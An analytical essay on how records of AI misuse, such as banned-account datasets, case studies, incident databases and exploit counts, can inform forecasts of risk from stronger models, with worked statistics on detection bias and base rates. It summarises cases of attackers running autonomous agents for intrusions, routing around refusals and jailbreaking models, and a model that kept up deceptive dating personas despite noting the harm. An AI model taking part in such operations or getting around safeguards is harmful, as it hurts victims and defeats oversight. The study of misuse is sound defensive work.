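# How far observed AI misuse can inform forecasts of risk from more capable models

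## What misuse records are and what a risk forecast asks of them

AI companies, governments and independent researchers record how people misuse AI systems, including in lists of banned accounts, published case studies, complaints to the police and public databases of incidents. Companies and governments also have to judge how much harm a more capable system could do, often before many people have used it. Past misuse is one of the few sources of evidence about what real attackers do, but researchers disagree about how much they can learn from it about the next system.

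A company about to release a stronger AI model has to decide how risky it is. It may have records of accounts it banned for misuse, but it has to work out how much it can learn from them about a model that none of those accounts had used. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) draws on records of this kind. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic selected these from a larger set of bans because it had enough detail on them to map the techniques used.

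Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system by a person or group to cause harm. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with contributions from over 100 experts, calls it malicious use. A coding agent that wipes its user's files by mistake does harm, but nobody intended it, so it isn't misuse. Observed misuse is misuse that someone has detected and recorded. A threat actor is whoever is trying to cause the harm, from a teenager to an intelligence service. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the models that count as frontier change. A safeguard is any measure that prevents, detects or limits misuse, whether inside the AI system (training a model to refuse) or outside it (a DNA supplier that checks its customers). Uplift is how much more a threat actor can do with an AI system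 than with the other tools available. Instructions that a search engine would have returned within seconds give almost no uplift, even if they look alarming in a transcript.

### What a complete forecast specifies

A ban list alone can't show whether misuse is rising. Suppose the company banned 400 accounts last year and 600 this year, while its users went from 100 million to 200 million. Bans rose by half, but bans per million users fell from four to three. If the company also doubled its team of investigators, neither figure is a good measure of how many people attempted misuse. The figures also don't show how bad the harm was or what the new model will change.

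A forecast that someone can check later must also state the harm and its severity, the period, the models available, the safeguards in place, and a probability (or, for common harms like fraud, a rate). In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, written at the research organisation SaferAI, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) point out that a prediction of "significantly" more damage is hard to prove wrong. A predicted tenfold increase can be checked against yearly damage figures. Murray and colleagues want claims of the form "X% probability of more than $Y in annual damage".

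The company's question might become how likely it is that attackers using the new model will break into a hospital network during 2027 and cause losses above $10 million, if the model is on public sale with the current safeguards running. This wording defines the event being forecast, though people could still disagree about who decides whether the attackers used the model.

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters for the annual probability of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert gave a baseline of 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models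 and the efficacy of safeguards*, adds that the forecasts were for 2028 and reports the effect of safeguards. If AI lets half of non-experts synthesise influenza virus, the median expert's figure is 1.25%. It drops to 0.4% if AI companies also protect their models against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) and the law makes sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA screen their customers and orders. The forecast for the same harm in the same year can therefore differ several-fold depending on details that a vaguer question would leave out.

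The assumption about available models can quickly go out of date. Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but according to the Forecasting Research Institute, OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. Evidence can also lower estimates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, most forecasters slightly reduced their 2028 estimates after seeing the results of a randomised trial of AI help with laboratory work.

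The definition of the harm matters just as much. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, puts his baseline at 0.15% a year, half the experts' 0.3%. But he counts only epidemics that one to five people start on purpose and that kill more than 10,000. The two percentages are for different events, so Righetti's lower figure doesn't show that he is more optimistic than the experts.

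### Plausibility, performance and observed use

A ban list is one kind of evidence about misuse. In *The PPOu Framework*, Goldstein and Sastry (2024) sort the evidence on whether people will use a given system for a given harmful purpose into three stages: plausibility, performance and observed use.

Plausibility is whether the system can perform a task even once. Before release, testers act as attackers and try to get it to do so. Goldstein and Sastry would also count a system that gets close, if later fine-tuning could plausibly close the gap. A negative result is less reliable, because the testers may have failed to find the right prompt or tools.

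Performance is how well the system does a task, how reliably and at what cost, and above all whether it beats the alternatives. Goldstein and Sastry illustrate the difference between plausibility and performance with a 2023 exercise in which MIT students got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens and explain how to make them. The exercise drew policymakers' attention, but it did not compare the chatbot with Google, so it was evidence of plausibility and not of uplift. Later studies that made a comparison had more mixed results.

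Observed use refers to whether people actually misuse AI. The evidence comes from companies' monitoring of their own users, from journalists and open-source investigators, and from incident databases. Its great advantage is that nobody has to guess what attackers want, since such guesses are often wrong. Goldstein and Sastry recount that in the 1980s, US government analysts worried that publishing encryption code would help the Soviets break into American networks, but the threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide.

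Goldstein and Sastry suggest looking at the application, actor and frequency of misuse in the records. For example, testers might have feared that a terrorist group would use a chatbot to devise a new chemical weapon. The records might instead show terrorists planning the time and place of an ordinary attack (a different application) or a poorly resourced state asking chemistry questions (a different actor). Or they might show that one person asked once, when the testers had imagined dozens of groups asking routinely. Any of these findings would change what the company ought to test for and block.

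Phishing shows why forecasts should take observed use seriously. Researchers had shown that language models could write effective phishing emails, and ChatGPT made such a model publicly available in November 2022. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) looked for a resulting increase in attacks. The FBI's complaints centre recorded no notable increase in phishing in 2023. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry group, saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away free domain names. Writing the emails was probably never what limited phishing. A forecast of a rise in phishing based on writing ability alone would have been wrong, at least over that period.

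Lukošiūtė and Swanda say another possible explanation is that criminals were slow to adopt the tools. A year later, Bengio and colleagues reported more evidence of AI use in real cyberattacks, by criminals and by groups linked to states. That is a reason not to assume the low level of misuse seen in 2023 would last, though the evidence isn't about phishing in particular.

### The projection problem

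Goldstein and Sastry see three limits to observed use as evidence. One is incomplete data. Much misuse goes undetected, and if the undetected cases differ systematically from the detected ones, the records give a distorted picture of misuse, which is called a selection effect. Even for AI-made fakes and scams, where there are many examples, Bengio and colleagues find no reliable statistics on how often the harm happens or how severe it is. Another limit is ethical, since this evidence builds up only after a model's release, and the people who may get hurt often had no say in the decision to release it.

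The remaining limit is what Goldstein and Sastry call projection, the step from today's system to a later one. People who ignored earlier tools may take up a new one, and a new model may be useful for something its predecessors could not do. Better monitoring would fill gaps in the data but would not help much with projection, because even a complete record of misuse would cover only the current model.

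Official bodies already treat present and future risks as separate questions. The UK AI Security Institute's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* opens with the questions of what AI can add to the criminal toolkit today and what it will be able to do in the future. The institute combines usage data with capability tests and risk modelling to answer them.

Goldstein and Sastry offer expert forecasting as a partial remedy. One example is the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see one another's reasoning and then revise. Goldstein and Sastry acknowledge that expert forecasts of AI progress on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, fell well short of what models had achieved by 2023. They also cite a review of 400 older long-term forecasts from 16 papers, which found that in most of the papers fewer than half of the forecasts had come true.

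### Breaking the risk into four factors

Projection gets easier to handle if a forecaster splits the risk into parts and asks which of them a new model would change:

expected yearly harm = capable actors × share who try × chance of success × harm if successful

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses almost the same breakdown, with attempts per actor per year in place of the share who try. Separating ability from willingness is useful here because a better model directly affects people's ability to do harm, while its effect on their wish to do harm is much less obvious.

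Here is the hospital example with invented numbers. With the current model, 2,000 people can attack a hospital network, 5% of them try in a given year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $5 million. The stronger model enables more people to attack, but nobody knows whether that means 200 more or 20,000 more.

| | Capable actors | Attempts | Successes | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
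| Current model | 2,000 | 100 | 2 | $10 million |
| Stronger model, 200 newly able | 2,200 | 110 | 2.2 | $11 million |
| Stronger model, 20,000 newly able | 22,000 | 1,100 | 22 | $110 million |

The company's records from the current year could be identical in both cases: about 100 attempts, minus the ones it missed. The tenfold difference comes from people who could not carry out the attack and so mostly did not try. Some unskilled people do try and get caught, which hints at how many others would try if they could. The newcomers might also give up sooner or fail more often than the table assumes. The ban notes can't settle which row of the table will prove right.

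The records are most directly informative about the share of people who attempt misuse. A banned account usually represents an attempt or the start of one, and the notes often give some idea of who was behind it and what they wanted. But the company has a count without a denominator, so turning it into a base rate (how often an event occurs per unit of exposure, such as per million users) takes further work. The company also sees only its own service. Zhang (2026) stresses in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, cannot monitor the use of those models at all.

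The records are less complete on the chance of success. The company sees the conversation but rarely what happened afterwards, and its own ban may have cut the attempt short. Any success rate it can work out also applies only to the current model with its current safeguards. Capability tests provide some of the missing information. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) describes frontier models that carried out multistep attacks on their own in practice networks without active defences, but could not yet complete a full attack against well-defended targets.

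The records help estimate how much harm a successful attempt would cause when the crime is common and victims report their losses, but they hardly help at all with disasters that have not happened. SaferAI's researchers complain in their methodology paper that there is little data on realised harm directly attributable to AI.

Misuse records contain little information about the number of capable actors, which in some domains may be the factor that changes most. Righetti estimates that about 89,000 people could currently engineer a dangerous virus without being stopped, and that the number would grow to about 981,000 if AI could coach people through the laboratory work and the planning. Hardly any of those extra people would appear on a ban list today. Zhang proposes that before testing a model, developers write down which threat actors they have in mind and describe their technical skill,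 knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. He argues that established catalogues of attacker behaviour don't serve this purpose because they were compiled from past attacks. One such catalogue is MITRE ATT&CK, which Anthropic used for its 832 accounts.

Experts also find some factors much harder to estimate than others. When Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity specialists how AI would change each part of one attack scenario, their estimates varied far more for the number of actors, the number of attempts and the damage than for the probabilities of success. Some of this difference arises because a probability cannot exceed one, while the number of actors or attempts has no such limit. Across the study's nine scenarios, no single factor accounted for most of the added risk. The researchers warn against basing decisions on their exact figures, but if the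 pattern is roughly right, a company that tracks only the number of attempts will miss much of what a stronger model changes.

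## What the records of AI misuse show and leave out

Besides AI companies' ban lists, forecasters can draw on incident databases, police and fraud statistics, and studies of criminal forums. Cases enter each source in a different way, and that largely determines which cases are missing from it.

### How a case enters the records

An AI company can see what its users ask for and how its model responds. Automated classifiers scan this traffic for prohibited use, and investigators look into suspicious accounts. If they conclude that someone is misusing the model, the company bans the account and may publish a report on the case. Outsiders therefore learn of a case only if the attacker used that company's model, the company noticed, and it chose to publish.

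OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, mostly publishes case studies. Its October 2026 report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, covers two influence campaigns. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, Russian operators ran a sham research centre in Latin America, while Iranian operators placed nearly 100 articles under the names of seven invented journalists. The centre's local staff apparently didn't know who they were working for and seem to have written much of its material themselves, so ChatGPT's logs held only part of the operation. The earliest Iranian article dates from July 2025, more than a year before OpenAI's report. OpenAI had already warned in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) that threat activity seldom stays on one platform and that an operator may use several AI models for different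 parts of the work.

Google can find cases through victims as well as through activity on its Gemini models, because it owns Mandiant, a firm that organisations call in after a break-in. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) is a series on misuse of Gemini and of other companies' tools. Its May edition drew on Mandiant's investigations, activity on Gemini and the group's own research, and its November edition describes attackers moving from simple prompting to teams of AI agents that work on their own. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports a case from the September edition, in which Mandiant was investigating a break-in at an organisation's cloud systems and found that the intruder had set up AI agents that compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours.

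An investigation that starts from the victim can find misuse of any model, including one that nobody monitors. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of such investigations in 2025. But the victim has to notice the break-in and call someone, and the investigators have to work out from the traces whether AI was used. In ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, says that all threat actors now probably use AI in some capacity. If he is right, counting AI-enabled attacks is the same as counting all attacks, and it would be more useful to measure how much AI contributed.

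Incident databases gather cases from many places into one format so that researchers can compare them. Goldstein and Sastry take as models aviation and healthcare, whose databases include near misses and harmless events as well as accidents. They note that voluntary and compulsory reporting may capture different shares of cases, and that this kind of reporting was designed for accidents. That matters a lot for misuse because a fraudster, unlike a pilot after a near miss, has no good reason to report a scam that nearly worked. A misuse database therefore depends on what victims, companies and journalists have already made public, and has the same gaps.

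Police and fraud statistics depend on victims realising what happened and reporting it. The UK AI Security Institute's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* points out that criminals often conceal fraud, and that reports don't always specify which model the criminals used or how well its defences worked. Someone who loses money to a fake romance can tell the police about the messages and the payments, but will rarely know whether a person or a model wrote the messages. These statistics can therefore capture large amounts of harm with hardly any information about AI's part in it.

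Researchers and journalists learn about what attackers want and what they sell one another by reading criminal forums, interviewing participants, and studying leaked chat logs. This material is mostly talk and advertising, and sellers exaggerate. In February 2026 Google described Xanthorox, a service on the criminal market that was advertised as running its own independent AI model. It actually used jailbroken access to commercial models. A researcher who took the advertisement at face value would have wrongly recorded a new criminal AI model.

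### Anthropic's year of banned accounts

The most detailed public dataset comes from Anthropic. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives the full results for the 832 accounts banned between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found the accounts. The team summarized each account's activity, extracted the techniques from the summary, and matched them to the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue. This produced 13,873 observations, covering 482 different techniques and all 14 of the catalogue's broader categories, called tactics.

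Each account also got a risk score from 0 to 100. Up to 35 points are for the threat actor, including how clear the intent is, how skilled the person seems and how they try to avoid detection. Up to 35 more are for how far the model could enable the harm, with more points for interfaces that make automation easier. The remaining points, up to 30, are for actual or potential impact. Claude grades the technical skill from the account's prompts and use of tools.

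Guru and colleagues add these parts together, although risk formulas usually multiply them. In their example, someone clearly intends harm and gets Claude to write working malware, but has no known victim. The impact score would be zero, so multiplying would make the total zero too, and investigators would miss a case they want to catch early. The drawback of adding is that the scores don't predict whether an attack will succeed. An account that scores 60 doesn't carry twice the expected harm of one that scores 30, so a forecaster can't use the scores directly to calculate expected losses.

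Most of the accounts used Claude to prepare attacks. Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67%) worked on malware, about 65% hid or disguised code, and about 55% worked on evading security tools. Activity inside a victim's network was much less common. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used Claude for lateral movement, or spreading from one machine to others after breaking in. The four categories that cover spreading, gaining higher privileges, taking data out and doing damage made up 8.7% of all observations. Some techniques common in real attacks, such as exploiting cloud infrastructure, were also rare. Attackers may do these things without AI, or with AI somewhere Anthropic can't see, and the dataset can't show which.

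Lateral movement was the best marker of a high score. Accounts that used it averaged 56.4 points, against 46.8 for the whole group. The usual signs of a serious attacker were much weaker markers. The number of techniques correlated with the score at only 0.27, so it accounts for about 7% of the variation. Technical skill was no better a marker once the researchers removed the skill points from the score.

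The figure that has attracted the most attention is the rise in the share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher, from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is helping attackers do more sophisticated things more easily, though they say better detection may have contributed. They also say that the number of attackers using AI is growing. That may well be true, but it doesn't follow from this trend, because the share of riskier accounts could rise while the total number of accounts fell.

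The techniques changed much less than the share of riskier accounts, which rose by two-thirds. The median account used 16 techniques in both halves. Looking up the accounts on a network rose by 8.9% and automated removal of data by 6.2%, while building attack tools fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. All four changes fit a move towards live operations.

Part of the contrast may come from where the cut-off between low and medium risk falls. Between a third and just over half of the accounts passed it, so it must lie near the middle of the scores, where many accounts are probably clustered. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points (an invented figure), an average rise of about 6 points would increase the share above the cut-off from 33.5% to 56.1%. Either worse behaviour or more complete evidence about each account could cause such a rise.

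### Why GTG-1002 looked ordinary

One threat actor, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002, got the maximum score of 100. Anthropic first reported on it in November 2025 as a suspected state-sponsored espionage campaign. It compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. Yet it used 30 techniques across 13 tactics, which Guru and colleagues compare to the profiles of dozens of medium-risk accounts. Several low-risk accounts used more than 30 techniques.

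GTG-1002 stood out for how much of the work it handed to the AI. The operators connected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to ordinary open-source security testing tools. The agent then scanned targets, broke into a web server, collected passwords and keys, used them to move through the victim's systems, and gathered the data it found. It chose what to probe next on its own. The operators set the strategy and directed the final download of the stolen data through the agent's tools.

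ATT&CK has entries for scanning, stealing credentials and moving between machines, but none for an AI that links these steps together without waiting for instructions. Suppose one person asks a chatbot for 30 separate scripts over several months and never runs most of them, while another has an agent carry out 30 steps in a row against a live target. If the steps are of the same types, the two people have identical ATT&CK profiles. All 13,873 observations fitted into existing categories only because the method left out any part of the behaviour that had no category.

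A forecaster who tracked only how often each technique appeared would have seen a fairly quiet year and missed an approach that Anthropic later found among many kinds of attacker. GTG-1002 did stand out by its score, but a score depends on how much investigators know, and they knew an unusual amount about this campaign, including who its victims were. An account that did similar things but that nobody traced to a victim might well have scored lower.

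### Cases that Anthropic chose for their novelty

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published three months after that study, instead presents case studies of operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases cover seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation (here, the covert use of Claude's answers to train a rival model). Anthropic says the cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones.

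Anthropic states that AI carried out or directed the work in most of the cyber operations it describes. But Anthropic selected novel cases, and an operation that AI runs by itself is more novel than one where somebody asks for help with a script. Its collection therefore overrepresents AI-run operations and can't be used to estimate how common they are. The cases do support CyberScoop's headline, *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, because a few examples are enough to show that small groups can do this, but they can't show how many do.

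The attackers in these cases used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one case, a distillation case, involved the stronger Fable or Mythos class. This was apparently the attempt by the Chinese AI company Zhipu to extract Fable's cyber skills. Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, and Zhipu switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because its staff judged the safeguards there to be weaker. The newest of these records therefore contain almost nothing on how people would misuse the class of model that a forecast is most likely to be about.

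The five biological cases raise the question of what counts as misuse. In the first, a reseller platform gave virologists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic offers no service, and Anthropic's classifier blocked a grant application for research that would have made a virus more dangerous. The platform later used other companies' models for requests that Claude would refuse. In the second, a researcher spent weeks planning bird flu experiments, but the classifiers restricted the work to Anthropic's weakest models, and Anthropic judged that the help was mainly clerical. In the third, a customer of another reseller had Opus 5 draft an entire grant application on poxviruses in about an hour. The other two cases involved toxins and venoms, and their stated aims were largely medical. The classifiers let most of that work through, as they were designed to.

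Anthropic doesn't claim that any of these scientists meant to cause harm. They broke its rules on access, and their research could serve either medicine or weapons. If misuse means deliberate use to cause harm, it isn't clear that any of the five qualifies, and counting them as biological misuse requires a judgement about intent that Anthropic declined to make. The company presents the cases as evidence that state-linked researchers evade its controls to use Claude in such work, and says explicitly that it isn't presenting them as evidence that an attack is imminent.

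Anthropic also says it reviewed 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable potential for harm. This review is a much better basis for an estimate than the five cases because it starts from a defined group and a fixed period and includes harmless work. However, it covers only the users whom Anthropic could link to those institutions.

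### Why recorded cases differ from the rest

The relation between the records and the world is simple to write down:

recorded cases = true cases × detection rate

If a company records 600 cases of AI misuse, the true total is 1,000 if it catches 60% of cases and 10,000 if it catches 6%. Cases are lost at several steps before they reach a published dataset. Suppose that 10,000 people try to use AI in cyberattacks, 6,000 of them use a monitored service, the company running it notices 1,200, and 600 of those leave enough detail to analyse. The overall detection rate is then 6%. Nobody knows the real figures for any of these steps.

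Records of AI misuse are subject to selection effects because some kinds of misuse are more likely to be recorded than others. If every kind were equally likely to be recorded, a low recording rate wouldn't matter much for many purposes, because the records would still be a fair sample.

The records of AI misuse seem to contain too many clumsy attackers, because skilled ones are better at avoiding notice. In its discussion of biological misuse, Anthropic says that people who openly state a wish to do harm are often unsophisticated, since capable actors disguise their purpose as legitimate research. Several of the weapons developers it caught had split their work across many sessions so that no single one would expose the project. Some requests look innocent even to a careful reader. One Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on dating apps, which talked to at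 least 25,000 people within two weeks. The instructions to the model read like those of an ordinary companion app, and a reader couldn't tell from any one conversation that users were being deceived and charged. But live attacks may also set off more alarms than quiet preparation, and would then be overrepresented. That would work in the opposite direction, and it's hard to say which effect is stronger.

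AI companies have no record of what people do with open-weight models on their own computers. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) suggest how much this could matter for fraud. AISI ran more than 20,000 trials on 14 text models, with tasks based on romance scams, impersonation of chief executives and identity theft. Only 5 to 7% of the answers looked ready to use or showed special insight, and nearly all of those came from open-weight models with weakened or removed safeguards. The models that helped most with fraud were therefore ones that criminals can use without an AI company recording it. The tests don't show which models criminals prefer, and they didn't cover fake images, voices or video.

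When a company strengthens its safeguards, some misuse will stop and some will move to where the company sees less of it, and the company's own count falls in either case. The reseller platform in Anthropic's first biological case sent sensitive requests elsewhere, and a Chinese military researcher in another case ran a private model alongside Claude. Some customers also use Claude under agreements that Anthropic won't retain their data, which leaves it less to investigate, and resellers have abused these agreements.

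Companies' interests also affect what they publish. When Goldstein and Sastry (who worked at OpenAI) reviewed the field in 2024, no outside body was checking whether AI companies catch the misuse they say they look for. In June 2026 OpenAI described accounts, probably Chinese, that tried to sway American debates about AI policy, partly by claiming that data centres, which OpenAI needs, raise electricity prices. In its distillation cases, Anthropic accuses its competitors. Both companies may be right about the facts, but they have more reason to look for and publish these cases than ones that would embarrass them. Still, Anthropic admits that Claude kept up the dating personas even in some conversations where it had noted the harm in its reasoning, and that the operator of the virology platform was back within days of a ban.

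Uneven detection can distort even a simple ratio. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* reports OpenAI's October 2025 statement that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to run them. Someone who pastes in a message and asks whether it's a scam is easy to recognise, while scammers try to avoid being recognised. If OpenAI's systems recognised 90% of the people checking for scams and 30% of the people running them, equal numbers of each would appear as a ratio of three to one.

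### Could better detection explain the rise?

The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's trend. Suppose that in each half of the year, 10,000 accounts misused Claude for cyberattacks, and 3,350 of them were of medium or higher risk. Suppose also that in the first half, Anthropic recorded 10% of the low-risk accounts and 10% of the riskier ones. In the second half, it still recorded 10% of the low-risk accounts, but it had become better at spotting the riskier ones and recorded 25.4% of them.

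| | True accounts | Share recorded | Recorded accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half, low risk | 6,650 | 10% | 665 |
| First half, medium risk or higher | 3,350 | 10% | 335 |
| Second half, low risk | 6,650 | 10% | 665 |
| Second half, medium risk or higher | 3,350 | 25.4% | 851 |

The riskier accounts make up 335 of 1,000 records (33.5%) in the first half and 851 of 1,516 (56.1%) in the second. This increase accounts for the entire published rise, and it occurs without any attacker changing their behaviour.

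The result doesn't depend on the invented totals. It follows from a relation between odds, where the odds are the number of riskier accounts divided by the number of low-risk ones:

recorded odds = true odds × (detection rate for riskier accounts ÷ detection rate for low-risk accounts)

The recorded odds rose from 0.50 to 1.28, a factor of about 2.5. This factor is the product of the change in the true odds and the change in relative detection. If riskier accounts became 1.5 times as likely to be recorded relative to low-risk ones, the true odds would still have to rise by a factor of 1.7. A true share that started at 33.5% would then reach about 46%, so roughly half of the rise in the recorded share would be real.

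A constant bias distorts a trend less. If Anthropic had always been half as likely to record a risky account as a low-risk one, the true shares would have been about 50% and 72%. Both published levels would be too low, but the factor of 2.5 would be correct. For judging whether misuse is getting worse, a mediocre detector that never changes is therefore more useful than a good one that keeps improving, though no responsible company would leave its detector unchanged just to keep its statistics comparable.

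A 2.5-fold shift in detection within a year would be large, and it would have to be specific to the riskier accounts, since a general improvement would leave the shares unchanged. Guru and colleagues argue that the change is real because more people asked for help with live operations inside networks. But that evidence comes from the same accounts, and if Anthropic got better at noticing live operations, its records would contain more of them even if attackers' behaviour stayed the same. Google's reports offer somewhat more independent support, because they also describe a move towards autonomous attacks and draw partly on investigations that began with a victim. However, Google also chooses cases for their interest. Some of the rise is probably real and some probably comes from better detection, but the published data provide no good way to estimate how much comes from each.

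### What would tell the explanations apart

The easiest test is to run today's detectors over last year's stored traffic. If the share of riskier accounts in the first half rises from 33.5% towards 56.1%, most of the published increase came from detection. If the share stays about the same, attackers probably changed. This works only where the company has kept the conversations, and the team would have to rescore both halves with the same version of the scoring system.

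Testers could also measure the detection rate directly. Every few months, they could open accounts without telling the investigators and stage the same mix of mock operations, including simple malware requests and simulated attacks on practice networks. If the investigators catch 10 of 50 staged attacks in spring and 25 of 50 in autumn, detection of that type has risen from 20% to 50%. However, these tests only cover the kinds of attacks that testers have thought of.

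Comparing two separately compiled lists can also help estimate how much misuse goes undetected. Suppose a company has banned 800 operations, breach investigators have found 100 that used its model, and 20 appear on both lists. The company caught 20 of the investigators' 100, which suggests a detection rate of 20% and a true total of about 4,000. This estimate assumes that being on one list doesn't make an operation more likely to be on the other. But careless attackers will tend to appear on both, so the true detection rate is probably lower and the total higher. Breach investigators also rarely come across people who wrote malware but never used it, so the comparison is of little use for estimating how many low-risk accounts go undetected.

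Misuse is too rare for reviewers to study it by checking a random sample of all accounts. If one account in 100,000 is involved in cyberattacks, reviewers who check 10,000 random accounts would most likely find none. They would need to sample more heavily from the groups where they expect misuse, so their findings would again depend partly on those expectations.

Collecting more bans of the same kind won't show whether the rise of 22.6 percentage points reflects a real change. If the 832 accounts split evenly between the two halves, the rise has a margin of error from chance alone of about 6.6 points either way, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. With 83,200 accounts the margin would shrink to 0.7 points. But in the worked example the real change is zero, and the larger dataset would still show a rise of 22.6 points, with more apparent certainty. Goldstein and Sastry make the same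 point about databases of cyberattacks, where gathering more cases doesn't solve the problem if the cases that never become public differ from those that do.

The next set of records may be even harder to compare with the last. Guru and colleagues say Anthropic has responded to their results by tuning its classifiers to catch techniques associated with high scores. This is a sensible way to stop dangerous attackers, but it will raise the share of high-scoring accounts among banned accounts even if attackers don't change what they do.

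## Base rates and the choice of comparison cases

Forecasters have to start from some number, usually a base rate, even though the records are incomplete. A base rate depends on exposure, the amount of opportunity for the event, measured in years, users, attempts or queries.

base rate = number of events ÷ exposure

If a company banned 600 of its 200 million users last year, its base rate was three bans per million users. A forecaster who applies that rate to the 300 million users the company expects next year would predict 900 bans. The past cases that a forecaster treats as comparable are called the reference class. Here the reference class is everyone who used the company's models last year, and the forecaster assumes that next year's users will behave like them.

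### Why forecasters start with past frequencies

Adding detail to a story about an attack makes it more convincing but less likely. Downes and Hobbs (2017), in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, describe a scenario in which terrorists buy nuclear material through contacts in Eastern Europe, ship it along drug routes to a safe haven, build a crude bomb, carry it to a capital city and set it off. Each of the five steps sounds possible, but if each had a 50% chance of success, the whole plan would succeed in about 3% of attempts.

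A forecaster who starts from a base rate has to ask how often similar events have happened. Anyone who wants a higher figure then has to say what has changed and by how much, and other people can check those claims. Car insurers, for example, charge young men higher premiums because British accident data show that they crash more often, without having to imagine a particular crash. The phishing forecasts of 2022 would also have been better if the forecasters had started from the existing number of complaints and asked why it wasn't higher.

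### How the denominator changes the answer

Software flaws show how much a base rate can depend on the choice of exposure. Researchers and companies register newly found flaws in a public catalogue, and VulnCheck, a security firm, tracks which ones attackers have exploited. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that VulnCheck found 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the number published in that period. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives totals for the year up to 13 November of 100,222 published and 1,363 exploited, also about 1.4%.

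On these figures, exploited flaws rose from 2.7 a day in the first half of the year to 6.4 a day between July and mid-November. The percentage of published flaws that were exploited did not show this rise because publication sped up by about as much. VulnCheck attributes most of the growth in publication to people searching for flaws with AI. The size of the rise in exploitation is uncertain. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard that merges VulnCheck's list with several others, had only 674 exploited flaws by the end of August, so either exploitation surged in the autumn or the two totals follow different counting rules.

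The comparison with the previous year also differs. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) reports 884 flaws first seen exploited in 2025, and Cornelißen reports that 48,150 flaws were published that year.

| | 2025 | 2026 to 13 November | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published flaws | 48,150 | 100,222 | +108% |
| Exploited flaws | 884 | 1,363 | +54% |
| Exploited per 100 published | 1.84 | 1.36 | −26% |
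| Exploited per day | 2.4 | 4.3 | +78% |

Exploitation fell by a quarter when measured per flaw, but rose by more than three-quarters when measured per day. The rate per flaw helps a security team decide whether a new flaw needs an emergency fix, while the number per day helps a government decide how many people it needs to respond to attacks.

The events counted in a base rate also have to come from the group they are divided by. VulnCheck's percentage divides the flaws first exploited in a period by the flaws published in that period, but many of the exploited flaws were published earlier. In the first half of 2026, the median gap between publication and first exploitation was 80 days. Garrity also did a separate count of flaws exploited within 31 days of publication and found roughly 200, in line with 2024 and 2025.

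The number of published flaws can rise because of changes in recording alone. More organisations may now register flaws, which would have raised the total somewhat even if nobody had found more of them. For that reason, the people behind Zero Day Clock refuse to divide exploited flaws by published ones. Counts of exploited flaws also depend on how they are defined. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation* (Greig, 2026) reports that Google counted 141 exploited flaws from January to August 2026, about a fifth of Zero Day Clock's number for the same months. Google counted 127 in the whole of 2025, so its daily rate rose by 67%. That is close to the 78% rise in VulnCheck's figures, even though the two firms' counts differ widely.

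Attackers had exploited 14 (1.3%) of the 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI. Garrity takes this as evidence that AI-found flaws are no more dangerous than others, and thinks the danger has been overhyped so far. He is probably right about the average flaw, though many of these were recent and attackers may still exploit them. But if AI finds tens of thousands more flaws a year and attackers exploit the same percentage of them, the number of exploited flaws will still rise.

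### Which past attacks are comparable?

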